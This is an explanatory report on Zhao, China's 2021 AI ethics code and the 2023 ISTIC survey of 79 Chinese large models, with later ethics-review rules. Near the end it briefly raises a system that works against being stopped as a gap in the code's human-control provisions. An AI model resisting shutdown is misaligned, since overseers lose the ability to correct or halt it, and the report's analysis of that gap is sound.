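Outside the index launches, two documents connect Zhao with these subjects: a 2021 journal article on the ethical risks of AI, and a survey of large models (the very large neural networks behind chatbots) that Zhao presented in Beijing in May 2023. An official ethics code issued between the two was far more specific about risk than any of Zhao's reported remarks on large models.

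### The 2021 article

Zhao and five co-authors published the article, 关于人工智能伦理风险的若干认识 (roughly "some views on the ethical risks of AI"), in the Chinese journal *China Soft Science*. *Ethical Risk Factors and Mechanisms in Artificial Intelligence Decision Making* cites it as appearing on the first twelve pages of the sixth issue of 2021.

The journal is a monthly, so the article probably came out about three months before the ethics code. Zhao therefore can't have been restating the code, though the article may draw on the governance principles that the ministry already had in 2019. The article also shows that Zhao treated AI ethics as a separate subject well before ChatGPT appeared. But its title and page range don't show which risks the six authors named, how they explained them or what remedies they proposed, so it's unclear whether Zhao went further than official policy.

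### The ethics code of September 2021

The national expert committee on AI governance, which Li Meng had cited in 2019 as proof of China's responsible attitude, issued the code on 25 September 2021. The ministry's notice of the next day contains all 25 articles. The committee said the code was meant to carry out the 2017 Plan and add detail to the governance principles. The code applies to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, and "managing" includes making policy, so it covers officials as well as companies.

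The six basic requirements are to improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy. The requirement on control and trustworthiness is the most specific. It gives people the right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. The requirement on responsibility states that humans bear the final responsibility. The one on ethical literacy includes a warning against both underestimating and exaggerating ethical risks.

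The 18 specific requirements divide by activity:

| Activity | Number | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 5 | Adapt governance to the technology, set an example, keep official power within limits, monitor risks and give early warning, stay open to different interests |
| Research and development | 4 | Review one's own work, improve data quality, make systems more transparent and reliable, avoid bias |
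| Supply | 4 | Obey market rules, control quality, tell users when a product contains AI, prepare for emergencies and compensation |
| Use | 5 | Use AI in good faith, avoid misuse, obey the law, report flaws, learn to operate systems safely |

Managers must not use their power improperly to infringe anyone's privacy, freedom or dignity. This is notable because a state committee is setting limits on the state. Suppliers must not use a monopoly over data or a platform to damage competition, and they must be ready to help the responsible parties intervene when a system goes wrong. Users should report security holes, gaps in the law and areas where regulation has fallen behind.

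The ban on harmful use again uses *anquan* to mean both safety and security. A single sentence forbids endangering national *anquan*, public *anquan* and production *anquan*, which in English would be national security, public safety and workplace safety. In the research section, the word heads a passage about systems that are explainable, controllable and resistant to interference, which is much closer to what English-speaking researchers call AI safety.

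CSET's English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), notes in its introduction that the code neither explains how its norms will be enforced nor mentions punishments. The committee interprets the code and guides its implementation, while companies, universities and local authorities "may" write more detailed rules. The code shows in detail what the government regarded as ethical risks in 2021, but it is weak evidence of how anyone behaved afterwards.

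### The 2023 survey of large models

ISTIC and the ministry's AI research centre worked with other research institutions to compile the *中国人工智能大模型地图研究报告*, a "map" of China's large models. Zhao headed both lead bodies and presented the results at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 28 May 2023, according to Huanqiu. The report came six months after the launch of ChatGPT and, of the releases since 2020, is the most clearly tied to Zhao's own organisations.

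The compilers used public information and found 79 Chinese models. *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (Cheng, 2023) gives the threshold as one billion parameters, the numerical values that a network adjusts during training. China Daily's bilingual version of the article adds in Chinese that the count was incomplete. This method misses models that a company or the army did not disclose, and it gives weak and strong models the same weight.

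Several English-language reports called all 79 "large language models", but the Chinese term *da moxing* (大模型) means "large model". The survey also included image models, multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, and specialised models for drug development, remote sensing and weather. Language was the most active field, followed by multimodal models, and there were few models for computer vision or speech. The figure of 79 therefore covers more than Chinese chatbots and more than generative AI, since a large model that classifies satellite images doesn't generate content.

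ThePrint reported the yearly figures for China and the United States.

| Year of release | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 |
| 2022 | 28 | 37 |
| 2023, to May | 19 | 18 |
| Sum | 79 | 96 |

The Chinese figures add up to 79, which suggests that they come from the same count as the headline total. China led the United States by one model in the first months of 2023 but was 17 behind over the whole period. This fits with CCTV's *我国已发布超10亿参数规模大模型79个* (2023), which ranked China second to the United States. Zhao said that the two countries together had over 80 per cent of the world's large models, which would leave fewer than 44 for all other countries.

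Teams in 14 provincial-level regions were developing large models. Cheng gives 38 for Beijing and 20 for Guangdong, which would be 73 per cent of the total. Zhang (2023), in *Beijing, Guangdong Lead China’s R&D of Large Language Models, Report Shows*, gives 28 for Beijing, which would lower the combined share to 61 per cent. The higher figure is probably right, because it appears in both the Chinese and the English coverage, and Beijing comes first either way. Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai had the most models and also bought the most AI servers in the previous three years. Most likely, computing power attracts developers and developers also buy more of it.

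Universities, research institutes and companies were all building large models, but the press accounts don't give a number for each. They do report that more than half of the models were open source, so others could use them for free. Zhao also mentioned weak links between universities and industry, which the 2019 Development Report had listed too. Cheng's English text has Zhao speaking of "declining cooperation", but the Chinese version has *reng buzu* (仍不足), "still insufficient", and China Daily's *China accelerating development of large language models* (2023) also has "still insufficient". "Declining" is a translation error, so the survey is not evidence that cooperation fell between 2019 and 2023.

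### What Zhao said about large models

Zhao's remarks at the forum were mostly about China's need to narrow the gap with the United States, coordinate its resources and research teams better, and speed up basic research. According to China Daily's article of 15 June, Zhao also called for models specialised in finance, medical care, electric power and other fields, arguing that practical uses and the data they bring would improve the technology.

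Governance came up once. In Cheng's English version, China should speed up research "so as to actively participate in global AI governance", which makes influence over the rules a reason for the research. In the Chinese, Zhao listed coordination, research and taking part in global governance side by side, all as means to the "orderly development" (有序发展) of large models. The Chinese gives governance a little more weight, though it is still only a clause.

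That clause restates policy. The 2017 Plan had already called for work with other countries on supervising AI, and the ethics code encourages cross-border cooperation towards a governance framework with broad consensus. The word "orderly" is also in the code, which is meant to promote healthy and sustainable AI development in an orderly way (有序推动). None of Zhao's reported remarks on ethics goes beyond the code. Zhao's additions were about research organisation and industrial use, which an ethics code wouldn't normally cover.

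The table compares the risks named in the code with those named in press accounts of the survey and of Zhao's remarks. The survey's full text may contain more than journalists reported.

| Risk | 2021 ethics code | Survey and Zhao's remarks, as reported in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes, a basic requirement | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes, with a right to stop any system | No |
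| Monopoly over data or platforms | Yes | No |
| Misinformation | Only through general bans on illegal or harmful use | No |
| Loss of jobs | No | No |
| Falling behind the United States | No | Yes |

Jobs are the most surprising omission from the code, since the 2017 Plan had treated employment as the first social risk of AI. The omission of misinformation is easier to explain, because in September 2021 few members of the public had used a machine that could write a convincing false news story on request. By May 2023 many had, so timing is a less convincing explanation for the absence of misinformation from the coverage of a survey of large models.

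The code also covers control less fully than the table implies. It gives people the right to stop an AI system and calls for systems to be controllable, but it doesn't cover a system that works against being stopped. It was also written for products with an identifiable supplier. That makes it a poor fit for the open-source models in the survey, because once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't switch off every copy. The press reported the open-source share as a sign of progress, and none of the coverage connected it with control.

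Zhao called for models in medicine and electric power, where a wrong answer matters more than in an office chatbot. The code requires suppliers to prevent products from harming people, property or privacy. Zhao may well have taken that duty for granted, but the published remarks are about improving the technology.

In the weeks after ChatGPT became a national preoccupation, other people quoted alongside Zhao did talk about commercial risks, chiefly dependence on foreign technology. Kai-Fu Lee, head of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, told Cheng that foreign companies might shut off their open-source technology. Lee also thought it risky to adapt a model trained abroad for China, because culture, user habits and laws differ. Dai Qionghai of Tsinghua University worried about basic technology and talent.

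A month after the forum, two Beijing city bodies announced ten applications of large AI models in fields such as medicine, finance and urban management, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Practical Applications of Large AI Models Launched in Beijing* (2023). This was in line with Zhao's advice, but the two bodies were not necessarily following it, since application had been central to Chinese AI policy from the start.

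All these remarks come from a few weeks in 2023, so they can't be taken as Zhao's views in 2026. ISTIC has since named at least one security risk, AI-driven cyberattacks, in its commentary on the 2026 index.

### From a code to ethics committees

While ISTIC was counting models, ministries were turning ethical principles into procedures. The 2023 trial measures on ethics review, which carry a science ministry document number, cover all of science and technology, including research on humans and animals. Under them, organisations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences should set up an ethics committee if their research touches on sensitive areas, and must give it staff, an office and money. This duty is firmer than anything in the 2021 code, but it doesn't cover AI work that nobody classes as sensitive.

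A later draft dealt only with AI and would require companies, universities and other bodies that create AI algorithms, models or systems to set up an ethics committee or hire an outside one. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft, describes the committees' task as confirming that the technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. The second test concerns political security, and a company could pass it with a biased or unreliable model.

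The government issued the final trial version of the rules in April 2026. Yao (2026) reported in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* that the rules' central aims include supporting innovation in ethics review and making more use of technical measures against ethical risks. Wei Yiming, an expert whom Yao quoted, said the rules extend and refine the existing system.

The science ministry published the 2021 code, but the industry ministry is listed first among the ten departments behind the 2026 rules. The industry ministry therefore seems to have taken over at least part of the lead on AI ethics from the science ministry, which ISTIC serves. If so, a lack of ethical detail in ISTIC's releases would be weak evidence that the Chinese government takes the subject lightly, because the detail would be in the industry ministry's rules.
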